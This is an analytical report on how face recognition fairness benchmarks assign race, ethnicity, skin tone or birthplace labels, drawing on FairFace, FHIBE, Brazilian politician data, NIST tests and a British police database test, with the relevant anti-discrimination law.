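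Khan and Fu had no record of how the people in the photographs described their own race. Instead, they trained a separate classifier on the faces and race labels in each of four datasets, holding back 20% of the faces for testing. Each classifier learned to imitate its dataset's labelers, so it could be used in their place to label faces they had never seen. Khan and Fu then ran all four classifiers on all four datasets.

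| Classifier trained on | Matched the labels of its own dataset | Matched the labels of the other three (average) |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% |

Every classifier did worse on the other datasets than on its own but still matched most of their labels, so the labelers must have shared many rules. The accuracy of BFW's classifier dropped the most, perhaps because that dataset has 20,000 photographs of only 800 people.

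A mismatch could mean that two datasets have different rules for similar faces, or that a classifier had not been trained on faces like the one it was labeling. To find out which, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts with different faces and trained a classifier on each part. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when labelers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. For every dataset except LAOFIW, the three classifiers trained on its parts agreed with each other more than the four trained on whole datasets did, even though each was trained on only a third as many faces.

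Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets' rules conflict. Their result supports this, but the differences were small. On faces from BFW, for example, kappa averaged 0.72 among classifiers trained on parts of the same dataset and 0.67 among classifiers trained on different datasets. Much of the disagreement therefore occurred between classifiers trained on the same dataset's labels, and some of it is probably ordinary classification error. Parts of one dataset also tend to lack the same kinds of faces, so classifiers trained on them may make the same wrong guess about an unfamiliar face, which would look like a shared rule.

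### Which racial categories are least stable

BFW and RFW have several photographs of each person, so Khan and Fu could check whether the classifiers disagreed more about some people than others. For a person with 25 photographs, the four classifiers give 100 labels, and if 90 are "white", the person scores 0.9. Every racial category had many people with high scores and many with low ones. Occasional bad photographs alone would have given few people low scores.

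Agreement also varied by category, with the highest average kappa for faces labeled Black (0.78), followed by Asian (0.73), South Asian (0.645) and white (0.615). The lowest score for any category in any dataset was 0.44, for white faces in FairFace.

"White" was the least stable category, which is surprising because American observers rarely disagree about who is white. The likely reason is that web pictures from around the world include many people from southern Europe, Latin America and the Middle East, and some of them have no obvious place in a scheme with four categories.

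Khan and Fu were more suspicious of the high agreement on Black faces. They thought the datasets might include only people who fit a common idea of what a Black person looks like. To test this, they collected 298 photographs of people from eight ethnic groups (two groups per racial category) and ran the four classifiers on them.

| Ethnic group | Photographs | Agreement between the classifiers (kappa) |
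|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi (from western South Asia) | 27 | 0.35 |

The classifiers agreed almost perfectly about Koreans and Icelanders but often disagreed about Filipinos and Sardinians. They were much less consistent about Ethiopians than about Gambians, though both groups are African. Khan and Fu point out that most African Americans descend from people in West or Central Africa, so datasets with many American photographs may contain few East African faces. They also found that, among faces labeled white, the classifiers were most likely to agree if the person was blond.

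The samples are small, and Khan and Fu picked the pictures by hand from lists of public figures, festivals and travel photography, so another set of pictures would give somewhat different scores. The gap between Gambians and Ethiopians is probably too large to be due to the choice of pictures, but the exact order of the eight groups is uncertain.

This method doesn't need anyone's declared race because it compares labels only with other labels. It can find faces that different labelers would put in different categories, but it can't determine which label the person would accept. High agreement also doesn't show that the labels are accurate. If all four datasets left out Ethiopians, the classifiers could agree on every Black face in them and still be unreliable for Ethiopians.

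A dataset with equal numbers of Black, white, Asian and South Asian faces can still leave out much of each group. A developer who tests mostly on Korean, Japanese and Chinese faces could report a low error rate for Asian people without knowing the error rate for Filipinos.

Some newer methods of labeling race are more likely to leave out people who don't look typical of their group. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labeled the race of people in a huge collection of captioned web images. It searched the captions for words such as "India", had three AI models label the race of the person in each of about 7 million images, and kept an image only if all three labels matched the search word. This filter removes many mistakes, but it also removes anyone who doesn't look the way all three models expect, such as a person from northeastern India with features more common in East Asia.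 The remaining images are useful for studying what software associates with a race, but they are a poor sample of the people who belong to it.

### Two photographs of Barack Obama

Some researchers have gone back to labeling race or ethnicity because they find skin tone even harder to label, although skin tone labels avoid arguments about who counts as Asian. *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) added ethnicity and sex labels to 16,256 images from WIDER FACE, a standard collection for testing face detection (locating faces in a picture). Another team had already labeled faces from the same collection by skin tone.

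Moussi and colleagues chose ethnicity mainly because the lighting in these pictures varies so much that they considered skin tone harder to judge. Two photographs of Barack Obama in their dataset made them more confident in this choice, because his skin looked much lighter in one than in the other. They also note that EU law protects people from discrimination by racial or ethnic origin but does not name skin tone.

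One person assigned all the labels by looking at the faces. The options were Asian, Black, Indian, white, "Undetermined" and "Other", which included Native Americans. The team deleted every image that contained a face in either of the last two categories, so that the detector would not train on unlabeled faces. About 71% of the remaining faces were labeled white.

The Obama example is a good argument against treating one photograph as a record of someone's skin, but it doesn't show that ethnicity is a better label for testing a face detector. If Obama's face is dark in a picture, that may be why the detector misses it. An ethnicity label is the same for both photographs and would hide this difference. Testers who want one label per person can base a single skin tone on several photographs, as Matias and colleagues did for *Skin Tone in the Wild*.

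Obama is also an unusual test of whether ethnicity is easy to see, because almost any annotator would recognize him and know that he is Black, whatever the lighting. His mother was white, and a stranger with similar parents might get different labels from different annotators. Labels from a single annotator can't show this disagreement.

Moussi and colleagues checked the labels with software that turns each face into a list of numbers. Faces with the same label mostly had similar numbers, and a simple classifier could usually predict a face's label from the labels of the most similar faces. This is evidence that the annotator was consistent, but only weak evidence that the labels were right, because an annotator who consistently applied a stereotype would pass the same check. Deleting the unclear faces also made the test easier to pass.

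The legal reason for using ethnicity is stronger, because skin tone results don't show a regulator whether a product works equally well for people of different ethnic origins. Labels made from photographs only approximate origin, but there may be nothing better for pictures of strangers. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data that fairness researchers use, calls such race labels "simplistic at best". It also says that labeling by outsiders may be the only way to test for some biases, such as bias in which people appear in image searches for different jobs.

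The team then trained a face detector, YOLOv5, on these images, leaving one group at a time out of the training data. The detector found Black faces least often in every version. When the training data included Black faces but left out either Asian or Indian faces, the detector found about 86% of the Black faces in the test images and between 89% and 92% of the faces in each other group. When the team left out Black faces, the detector found only 83.5% of them. Leaving out Asian or Indian faces did not reduce detection of the group left out.

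The team gave each group test images of similar difficulty, so blur and hidden faces probably don't explain the gap, but skin tone might. The detector did about as well on Indian faces as on Asian ones, although some of the Indian faces probably had dark skin. Nobody can check whether it missed the darkest of them more often without skin tone labels, which the team rejected because skin tone varied with lighting.

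### Brazilian politicians who declared their race

Researchers don't need annotators to label race if the people pictured have already declared it publicly. *UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) uses the race that Brazilian candidates for office declare when they register with the electoral court. It links these declarations and the official portraits to online videos of elected politicians. In the test, software must match each of 547,519 video frames of 5,103 politicians to the right person among 70,861 portraits.

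The race labels follow the Brazilian census, which combines race and color in one classification. In the 2022 census, 45.3% of people were *parda*, 43.5% white, 10.2% black, 0.6% indigenous and 0.4% yellow, a category mostly for people of East Asian descent. Diano and colleagues leave *parda* untranslated because English terms such as "mixed-race" imply something about a person's parents. The Brazilian category depends on appearance and on how society sees people, and siblings with the same parents can legitimately declare different categories.

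*Parda* is therefore partly a description of skin color and partly a social group, and American datasets have no equivalent. An American annotator would probably divide these politicians among Black, white and Hispanic, and a four-category dataset would have no category for the largest group in Brazil.

Declared labels also prevent a kind of circular reasoning. When annotators decide who is Black by looking at faces, the people in the group look alike to some degree, so a tester can't tell how the software would treat members who look different. The Brazilian politicians declared their own race, so they belong to their groups regardless of how they look in the videos.

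Diano and colleagues kept poor-quality frames and sorted all frames into three levels of difficulty. They tested one widely used type of recognition software, a ResNet50 network trained with the ArcFace method.

| Difficulty | Frames | Right politician ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| easy | 240,085 | 99.97% |
| medium | 280,008 | 98.97% |
| hard | 27,426 | 19.10% |

The software was close to perfect for every racial group on easy and medium frames. On hard frames it was most accurate for white politicians, followed by black and *parda* politicians, whose results were almost the same, and least accurate for yellow and indigenous politicians. In another version of the test, in which some of the people in the videos had no portrait in the database, the software did best on indigenous politicians and worst on yellow ones, with the other groups near the average. Indigenous people are a very small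 share of Brazilians, so their results may depend on a few individuals. The software did poorly on yellow politicians in both versions, which makes that result more believable, though that group is small too.

The difficulty levels make the group comparison hard to interpret. The team used recognition software, apparently of the same kind they were testing, to measure how similar each frame was to the politician's portrait, and called a frame hard if the similarity was 0.30 or less. Nobody rated the quality of the frames, so a low score could mean that the frame is blurry or that the software handles that person's face badly. The software's poor results on hard frames are therefore partly a consequence of how the team chose them.

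Comparing groups within one difficulty level can therefore hide a real gap. Suppose the software is right on 19% of hard frames and 99% of the rest for both white and *parda* politicians. If 5% of white politicians' frames are hard and 10% of *parda* politicians' frames are, overall accuracy is 95% for white politicians and 91% for *parda* ones, even though there is no gap at either level. A tester should also compare what share of each group's frames are hard, and should rate picture quality with a measure that doesn't depend on the software.

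Diano and colleagues warn that electoral quotas and public funding tied to race may affect which race politicians declare. A candidate whom most people would call white might therefore declare *parda*. If many did so, the *parda* group would include more people whom the software treats like white politicians, and the test would understate any gap between the groups. Elected politicians also differ from other Brazilians in many ways, and the team tested only one type of software.

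### Sony's benchmark

The politicians declared their race when they ran for election. Sony AI, the electronics company's research group, instead asked people to provide photographs and information about themselves for fairness testing. It released the resulting Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) in November 2025 and described it in *Nature*. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) lists 10,318 images of 1,981 people. According to Engadget's *Sony has a new benchmark for ethical AI*, the participants came from more than 80 countries.

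Sony's *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (2025) lists race and ethnicity as socially constructed concepts that the team avoided labeling. Participants instead reported their ancestry, nationality, age and pronouns. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang, who leads the project, explains that the team asked for pronouns rather than gender identity because people usually share their pronouns publicly and pronouns reveal less about a person.

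Participants also reported their natural skin tone and the one that appeared in each photograph, and did the same for hair and eye color. This solves the problem that Moussi and colleagues had with Obama. A tester can use the natural skin tone to group people and the apparent one to check whether a dark picture caused an error. Sony's checkers could correct an apparent skin tone that didn't match the photograph, but they had to accept the natural skin tone and ancestry that the participant gave.

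Participants had to sign a consent form that explained how others would use the images and warned of risks such as deepfakes. Sony required its contractors to pay them at least their local minimum wage. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their pay, and Sony has a process to handle requests within 30 days. It then releases a version of the dataset without their pictures and tells everyone who downloaded the old version to delete it. Withdrawal can't undo research or software already produced from the images.

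Sony's terms ban using the data to train software, except for tools that detect or reduce bias, and also ban using it to predict anyone's race or gender. Khan and Fu's method needs race classifiers, so a researcher could not repeat it with these pictures without special permission. This limit on research is reasonable, because without it a public collection of faces with reliable ancestry labels would help anyone who wanted to build such a classifier for worse purposes.

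The images cost about $308,500 to collect, and quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total is roughly $380 per person, not counting the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. Few universities could afford this, which is probably the main reason so many datasets still have labels from onlookers.

The need for consent also limited who could take part. Sony excluded children, people in mainland China, and residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington, and it required participants to pass a short English test. People of Asian ancestry are still overrepresented in the benchmark, but probably very few of them live in mainland China. Older people and people with lighter skin are underrepresented.

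The blog post *FHIBE*, by the project's leader, reports that software for tasks such as finding faces and people tended to work better on younger people and people with lighter skin, though results varied by program and task. It also reports that CLIP, which matches pictures with text, got some people's gender wrong because of their hairstyles. BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, associated people of African ancestry with rural settings and crime more often than other people.

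Ancestry may not be the most useful label for testing BLIP-2. The model had only a picture, so its output must have depended on how people looked or on their surroundings. "African ancestry" covers people from Egypt, Ethiopia and Nigeria, whom strangers may assign to different races. If the model linked crime mainly with people who looked Black, the average for everyone of African ancestry would understate the problem. An annotator's impression of race has faults, but it would be closer to the information in the picture.

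### What self-declaration repairs

Declared labels fix several of the faults that Khan and Fu found. Declared groups include Ethiopians who don't match an annotator's idea of a Black person, and Filipinos whom an annotator might not call Asian. The labels also don't change with the lighting. People can decline to declare a race, but they can't decline when a stranger labels their picture from the web.

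But the race a person declares may not match how strangers or software treat them, because both respond to appearance. A test that uses declared race can therefore miss a failure on people who look Black to strangers but call themselves something else.

The race a person declares can also change over time or with the setting. The review *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* reports that 6.1% of respondents in one US census analysis, about 9.8 million people, gave a different race in 2010 than in 2000. In a survey of American teenagers in the 1990s, 12% gave one race at home and another at school. A declaration shows how someone answered a particular form on a particular day, so a dataset should record the question and the date along with the answer.

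The review generally recommends self-reported race, but suggests also recording observed race in studies of discrimination. A tester with both labels could look at people whose two labels differ. If software fails on people who look Asian to annotators, whether or not they call themselves Asian, the cause is probably something visible. If it fails mainly on people who call themselves Asian but don't look Asian to annotators, a test using only the annotators' labels would miss the problem.

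### Who gets the wrong label

Hospital records provide one of the largest comparisons of observed and declared race. Until 2003, staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs recorded patients' race by looking at them, and after that the department asked patients. Sohn, Zhang and colleagues (2006), in *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards*, compared the old and new records of nearly a million veterans. The records matched for about 95% of veterans, but agreement differed greatly between groups.

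| What patients called themselves | Staff had recorded the same | Staff had recorded "white" |
|---|---|---|
| white | 98% | (same) |
| African American | 94% | 5% |
| white Hispanic | 83% | 12% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 35% | 47% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 32% | 58% |
| Black Hispanic | 27% | 3% |

Some of these errors may come from clerks who entered "white" by default. The old records would badly distort a fairness test. The Asian or Pacific Islander group would contain only about a third of the people who belonged in it, though it would look well labeled because 87% of the patients recorded in it agreed with the label. Nearly three quarters of the missing people would be in the white group, where they would make up less than 1% of the total. If software failed on 10% of these misrecorded patients and 1% of white patients, the error rate for the "white" group would rise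 only from 1% to about 1.1%, too little for anyone to notice.

Observers can also disagree with each other about a person's race. In *Inter-Observer Agreement on Subjects' Race and Race-Informative Characteristics*, pairs of American observers agreed 96% of the time about African Americans and 94% about European Americans, but only 75% about Native Americans, whom they often confused with Hispanic Americans.

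People are no better at labeling generated faces. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), participants reliably recognized faces that image generators had been asked to make Asian, Black or white, but not faces from the other three racial categories, so the researchers merged those three into "Others". Two human reviewers for *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* disagreed about the race of some generated people, and Google's Gemini tended to label as Hispanic some of the people the reviewers called white. Hispanic people can have any skin color or features, so neither an observer nor a program can be trained to identify them reliably by sight.

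The mismatch is larger in Latin America. According to the health research review, interviewers and respondents agreed on race for 75% of people in a Brazilian survey and 61% in a survey of several Latin American countries. Annotators would probably have given a large share of the politicians in Diano's videos a different race from the one they declared, which might have changed the ranking of the groups.

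### Multiracial people

People with parents of different races are among the hardest to label by sight. For *Chicago Face Database*, Ma, Kantner and Wittenbrink (2020) photographed 88 multiracial people from the Los Angeles area, most with some Asian and some European ancestry, under identical studio lighting. They then asked 499 online raters in the United States to choose a race for the people photographed, with "biracial or multiracial" among the options.

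| Race the raters chose | Average share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Latino | 26% |
| Black | 21% |
| Asian | 21% |
| white | 19% |
| biracial or multiracial | 10% |
| other | 3% |

Everyone in the photographs was biracial or multiracial, but raters chose "biracial or multiracial" only about one time in ten. Not all the other answers were mistakes, because a rater who thought someone was part Asian might still have chosen "Asian", and some of the people photographed may have had Latino ancestry. But Ma and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people often labeled computer-made blends of one Black and one white face as Hispanic. Neither original face was Hispanic, so this label can't have been even partly right.

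These labeling errors occurred even with good lighting and standard poses, so better photographs would not solve the problem. More annotators would not solve it either, because averaging their answers would only produce one of the wrong categories. Most of the face datasets described here have no multiracial category.

Asking people their race avoids having others label them, but some people report more than one race, and testers must decide how to count them. Multiracial people were fewer than 1% of the veterans in Sohn's study, usually too small a group to report separately in a fairness test. Sohn and colleagues describe four rules for putting them into larger groups. Someone who reports being white, African American and Asian can be counted in the smallest of these groups (Asian), the largest (white), or the largest other than white (African American), or as one third of a person in each.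 Sony counted its annotators' ancestry in fractions like these.

The rule for counting multiracial people hardly affects the error rate of a large group such as white Americans, but it could change the result for a small group such as American Indians, many of whom also report another race. In a small group, a few dozen multiracial people may be a large share of the total. A tester can calculate the error rates under all four rules and report whether the gap between groups depends on the rule.

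## Government tests that group people by race or birthplace

Many academic researchers now sort faces by skin tone, but the government agencies that run the largest tests of face recognition do not. NIST, the US standards agency, groups people by race or country of birth. Britain's National Physical Laboratory groups them by self-reported ethnicity. Both agencies depend on photographs that officials took for other purposes, so they mostly have to use the categories those officials recorded.

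### The records that came with NIST's photographs

For their 2019 study, Grother and colleagues ran 189 programs from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The records listed race for the mugshots and country of birth for the other photographs, but did not include skin tone.

The team could have used software to estimate skin tone from the images, but they expected it to work better on some groups than on others. Later Homeland Security experiments with a skin color meter gave another reason for caution, because the same face could look very light in one picture and very dark in another. The mugshots might have supported a rough estimate, because police photograph people to a common standard, but the border photographs probably would not have, because officers take them in a hurry.

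NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides from December 2025, explains how the agency now chooses its birthplace groups. NIST rejected "Asia" as a group because it would combine people who look too different from one another. Ethnic groups within a country would be more precise, since Nigeria alone has Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many others, but the records are not that detailed. NIST therefore uses countries and combines neighboring ones to get larger samples. Its West African group covers eight countries, including Ghana, Nigeria and Senegal, and its East Asian group covers China, Japan, Korea and Taiwan.

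NIST considers visible traits only when it decides which countries to group together. As in 2019, it leaves out countries with a lot of migration between continents, such as the United States, Britain and France. The results therefore describe people born in Lagos or Seoul better than they describe Black Londoners or Korean Americans. A woman of Indian descent born in Kenya would count as East African, although NIST's choice of countries should make such cases uncommon. Grother and colleagues add that birthplace itself matters for software that checks travelers.

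### The 2019 results

Grother and colleagues found that the false match rate often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while the false non-match rate usually differed by a factor of less than 3. The groups that did worst varied with the photographs.

| Photographs | Highest false match rates | Lowest false match rates |
|---|---|---|
| immigration applications, grouped by birthplace | West African, East African and East Asian people | Eastern European people |
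| US mugshots, grouped by race | American Indians, with raised rates for African American and Asian people | not stated for all programs |

South Asian and Central American people had false match rates almost as high as those of the African and East Asian groups. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men. The birthplace groups included no American Indians, so the team could find the high rate for American Indians only in the mugshots, which had race labels.

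Several programs from Chinese developers reversed part of the pattern, with low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on white faces. Grother and colleagues treat a developer's location as a rough sign of whose faces the developer used for training. They didn't test this explanation, but the reversal is strong evidence that the problem is not in the faces themselves, because the programs received the same photographs and ranked the groups differently.

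The team also found more false matches for African American women in database searches. Price (2019), in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, reports that this test used only one collection of 1.6 million FBI mugshots. Some search programs had no detectable gap in false matches and were also among the most accurate.

The Security Industry Association thought people were making too much of the gaps. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites one program with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women and 0.025% for Black men, 10 times and 2.5 times the rate for white men. The association points out that even the highest of these rates is only one in a thousand, and that companies are less likely to sell the worst programs NIST tested.

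That defense is fair for software that compares two photographs, such as a phone lock, but weak for software that searches a database, because each search makes many comparisons. At a false match rate of 0.1%, comparing one Black woman's photograph with those of 10,000 other Black women would produce about ten false matches. An operator would raise the threshold to avoid this and then miss more correct matches.

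### What a split into light and dark skin would miss

In a June 2026 talk, Grother showed how often a program from the company Innovatrics confused two men aged 20 to 35 who were born in the same country. He had used the same figures in earlier slides.

| Both men born in | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| Japan | 1 in 3,700 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

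The program falsely matched Vietnamese men about as often as Ghanaian men, although Ghanaian men usually have much darker skin. If a tester sorted the Polish, Japanese and Ghanaian men by skin tone instead of birthplace, most of the Polish and Japanese men would probably be in the lighter group. With equal numbers of each, the lighter group's average false match rate would be about 1 in 6,400, and the tester would report that the program makes false matches four times as often on dark skin. The tester would not report that it makes them six times as often on Japanese men as on Polish men.

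The way the tester pairs the photographs could distort the result further. The program almost never confuses a Polish man with a Japanese man. If the tester draws pairs at random from the lighter group, half of them will contain one man from each country, and the group's false match rate will drop to about 1 in 12,800. The darker group's false match rate would then be eight times the lighter group's, partly because the lighter group is more mixed. Combining several populations in one skin tone group tends by itself to lower the group's false match rate.

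NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page that summarizes its verification tests, describes comparing only pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. Five regions, five age groups and two sexes make 50 groups for each program. The page's table lists each program's highest group rate divided by its lowest, because the worst case matters more to NIST than the smallest gaps between groups.

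### Gaps in the latest tests

The December 2025 slides cover searches, for which NIST now publishes results by sex and four regions of birth. The test database has about 728,000 border photographs of 350,000 people. NIST searches it with about 858,000 higher-quality photographs from application offices, some of which show people who are not in the database. The false positive rate is the share of searches for those people that wrongly return a match above the threshold.

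This rate depends on who is in the database as well as on the software. For programs that compare the photograph with every entry in turn, NIST uses an approximation:

false positive rate ≈ false match rate × number of people from the same group in the database

NIST's example has a database of 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software falsely matches women to women at a rate of 1 in 100,000, and men to men at a rate of 1 in 10 million. It never matches a woman to a man. The false positive rate is 20,000 ÷ 100,000, or 20%, for women, and 80,000 ÷ 10 million, or 0.8%, for men. Women make up a fifth of the database, but if the operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in it, about 200 of the women and 8 of the men will match someone. (The exact figure for women is 18%, because a single search can produce more than one false match.)

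In its test, NIST set each program's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women gave a false positive. For one program, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, or roughly 40%. In another of NIST's examples, the rate for West African women was 19 times higher, and in a third, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

Some of the difference comes from the database, which has 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. Dividing each group's false positive rate by its number of women cuts the gap for East Asian women from 200-fold to about 60-fold and raises the gap for West African women from 19-fold to about 50-fold. The false positive rates alone make the software look far better on West African women than on East Asian women, mostly because the database has fewer West African women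 to confuse them with.

NIST reports that the leading programs are very accurate but still usually make more false matches on Asian and African faces, on women, and on the old and very young. The Innovatrics program falsely matched about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported that these differences persisted in NIST's September 2026 verification results. Some developers have reduced their gaps since 2019, so a buyer needs results for the particular program. NIST advises setting the threshold to suit the group with the highest false positive rate, which protects that group but causes more missed matches for everyone.

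### A test of Britain's police database

British police forces run about 25,000 face searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. These figures come from *Summary* (2025), which the government published alongside an independent test of the Cognitec software used for these searches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives the full results.

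The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76, most of them from agencies for actors and extras and the rest from the police cadets. Of these, 168 gave their ethnicity as white, 111 as Black, 98 as Asian and 24 as mixed or other. Photographers took custody-style portraits and ordinary pictures indoors and outdoors, and the volunteers took selfies. The laboratory searched for these faces among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each sex in each of the three main ethnic groups.

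When the right person was in the database, the software ranked them first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. It made more serious errors when the right person was absent. The table gives the false positive rate at two thresholds. It also gives the share of searches that found the right person at a stricter threshold, where no search gave a false positive.

| Group | False positives, threshold 0.7 | False positives, threshold 0.8 | Right person found, threshold 0.9 |
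|---|---|---|---|
| white men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 90.5% |
| white women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 90.1% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the rates for whole ethnic groups were 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself, so the rate probably comes from a single volunteer. The gap is too large to be chance, but the ratio of more than 100 to 1 is imprecise.

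Black men had far fewer false positives than Black women, and fewer than Asian men, at both thresholds, so the results do not fit a simple effect of dark skin. The averages for Black people do not show this difference between men and women. In British police records, unlike in most American datasets, "Asian" mainly covers people of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi descent, so the British and American results for "Asian" faces are largely about different people.

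Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false positives, but the software then missed 17% of the Black men who were in the database, compared with 1% of the Asian men. The summary gives the software a success rate of more than 99% at the setting police used. In the laboratory's results, this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps in false positives were large.

### Who gets searched and who gets listed

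A false positive in a police search harms someone in the database, who turns up on a list of possible suspects, rather than the unknown person in the picture. The laboratory calculated who would top these lists if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests in England and Wales. The table's first column of figures is worked out from the arrest numbers in the laboratory's report.

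| Group | Share of searches | Share of wrong top candidates, no threshold | Share of wrong top candidates, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| white men | 69% | 47% | 29% |
| white women | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |

With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women would have made up 37% of the wrong top candidates at this threshold. The laboratory concluded that the choice of whom to search for can matter more than bias in the software. That choice accounts for the drop from 37% to 9%, but 9% is still about nine times Black women's share of the searches. The calculation also assumes that the database has as many photographs of Black women as of white men. The national database almost certainly has far fewer, so the software would list Black women less often than in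 the table.

Applying a threshold makes the shares more unequal but reduces the number of people wrongly listed in every ethnic group. In these searches, with a threshold of 0.7, only 13% of those for someone absent from the database returned anyone. A police force that cared only about equal shares would use no threshold, and would list more innocent people as a result.

In response to the test, the government bought a different program, which it said could run at settings with no significant gaps between groups, and asked the police inspectorate to carry out an inspection. The police reissued their guidance, reminding officers to check each match by eye. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, called it "disappointing that we had not previously been told" about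 the bias. Two police and crime commissioners concluded, in a statement from their national association, the APCC, that police had used the software without adequate safeguards.

Britain has kept the same groups in its later tests. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* describes a test of software for scanning crowds, carried out by the National Physical Laboratory (2026). The laboratory reused the earlier volunteers' photographs and looked for gaps by ethnicity, age and gender.

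### Race and color in the law

British police have a legal reason to test by ethnicity. The Public Sector Equality Duty requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics, including race. The Equality Act 2010 defines race to include color, nationality, and ethnic or national origins. Skin tone results could therefore be relevant to the duty, but they would not show whether a police force's software disadvantages British Pakistanis.

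The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 lists race, color and national origin as separate grounds of discrimination, both for employers and for programs that receive federal money. Tests by race label, skin tone and birthplace are therefore evidence about different kinds of discrimination. NIST's birthplace groups come closest to national origin. If a facial recognition time clock fails on dark-skinned workers of every race, a skin tone test would support a complaint about color, while a race test might hide the failures in its averages. If the clock fails on East Asian workers of every skin tone, only a test by race or national origin would support their complaint.

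European law makes racial data hard to collect. The General Data Protection Regulation bans the processing of personal data that reveals racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, added an exception for developers of high-risk AI systems who need such data to find and correct bias. They had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough. They also had to limit access to the racial data, avoid sharing it with other parties, and delete it after correcting the bias.

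Neither law names skin tone, but a skin tone label could fall under the same ban if it reveals someone's racial origin, so switching from race to skin tone may not avoid the rules. Because developers must delete the data, they may have to collect it all again to test the next version of their software.

### Operational tests and laboratory studies

Police in London and South Wales knew from NIST's results that their software was among the better programs, but they commissioned their own test to learn how it performed in the conditions they used it in, according to the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*. The results of such a test can depend on the threshold or the database as much as on the software. In the Cognitec test, for example, people aged 42 and over had the fewest false positives, whereas NIST had found high false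 match rates in the elderly. The British result may only mean that the database included few older people, since three quarters of its photographs showed people aged 40 or younger.

Even the British test only partly reproduced police use. Its volunteers posed for clear photographs, while police often search with stills from security cameras and doorbells. Its database was about a hundredth the size of the real one, and a larger database gives more false positives at the same threshold. The test also left out the officers who review the software's suggested matches, so it doesn't show how often they catch the software's mistakes.

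Laboratory studies are better at finding causes. The Homeland Security team could link one traveler kiosk's failures to skin lightness because it had a meter reading for each volunteer. Neither NIST's photographs nor the British test, as the laboratory ran it, could support that kind of conclusion. But the 401 British volunteers were there in person, and a meter reading takes seconds. With readings for the 111 Black volunteers, the laboratory could have checked whether the false positives were concentrated among those with the darkest skin.

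The Home Office could act without knowing the cause because it could buy another program. Cognitec's engineers have to fix theirs, and they would learn little from the ethnicity figures about which facial features the software confuses.
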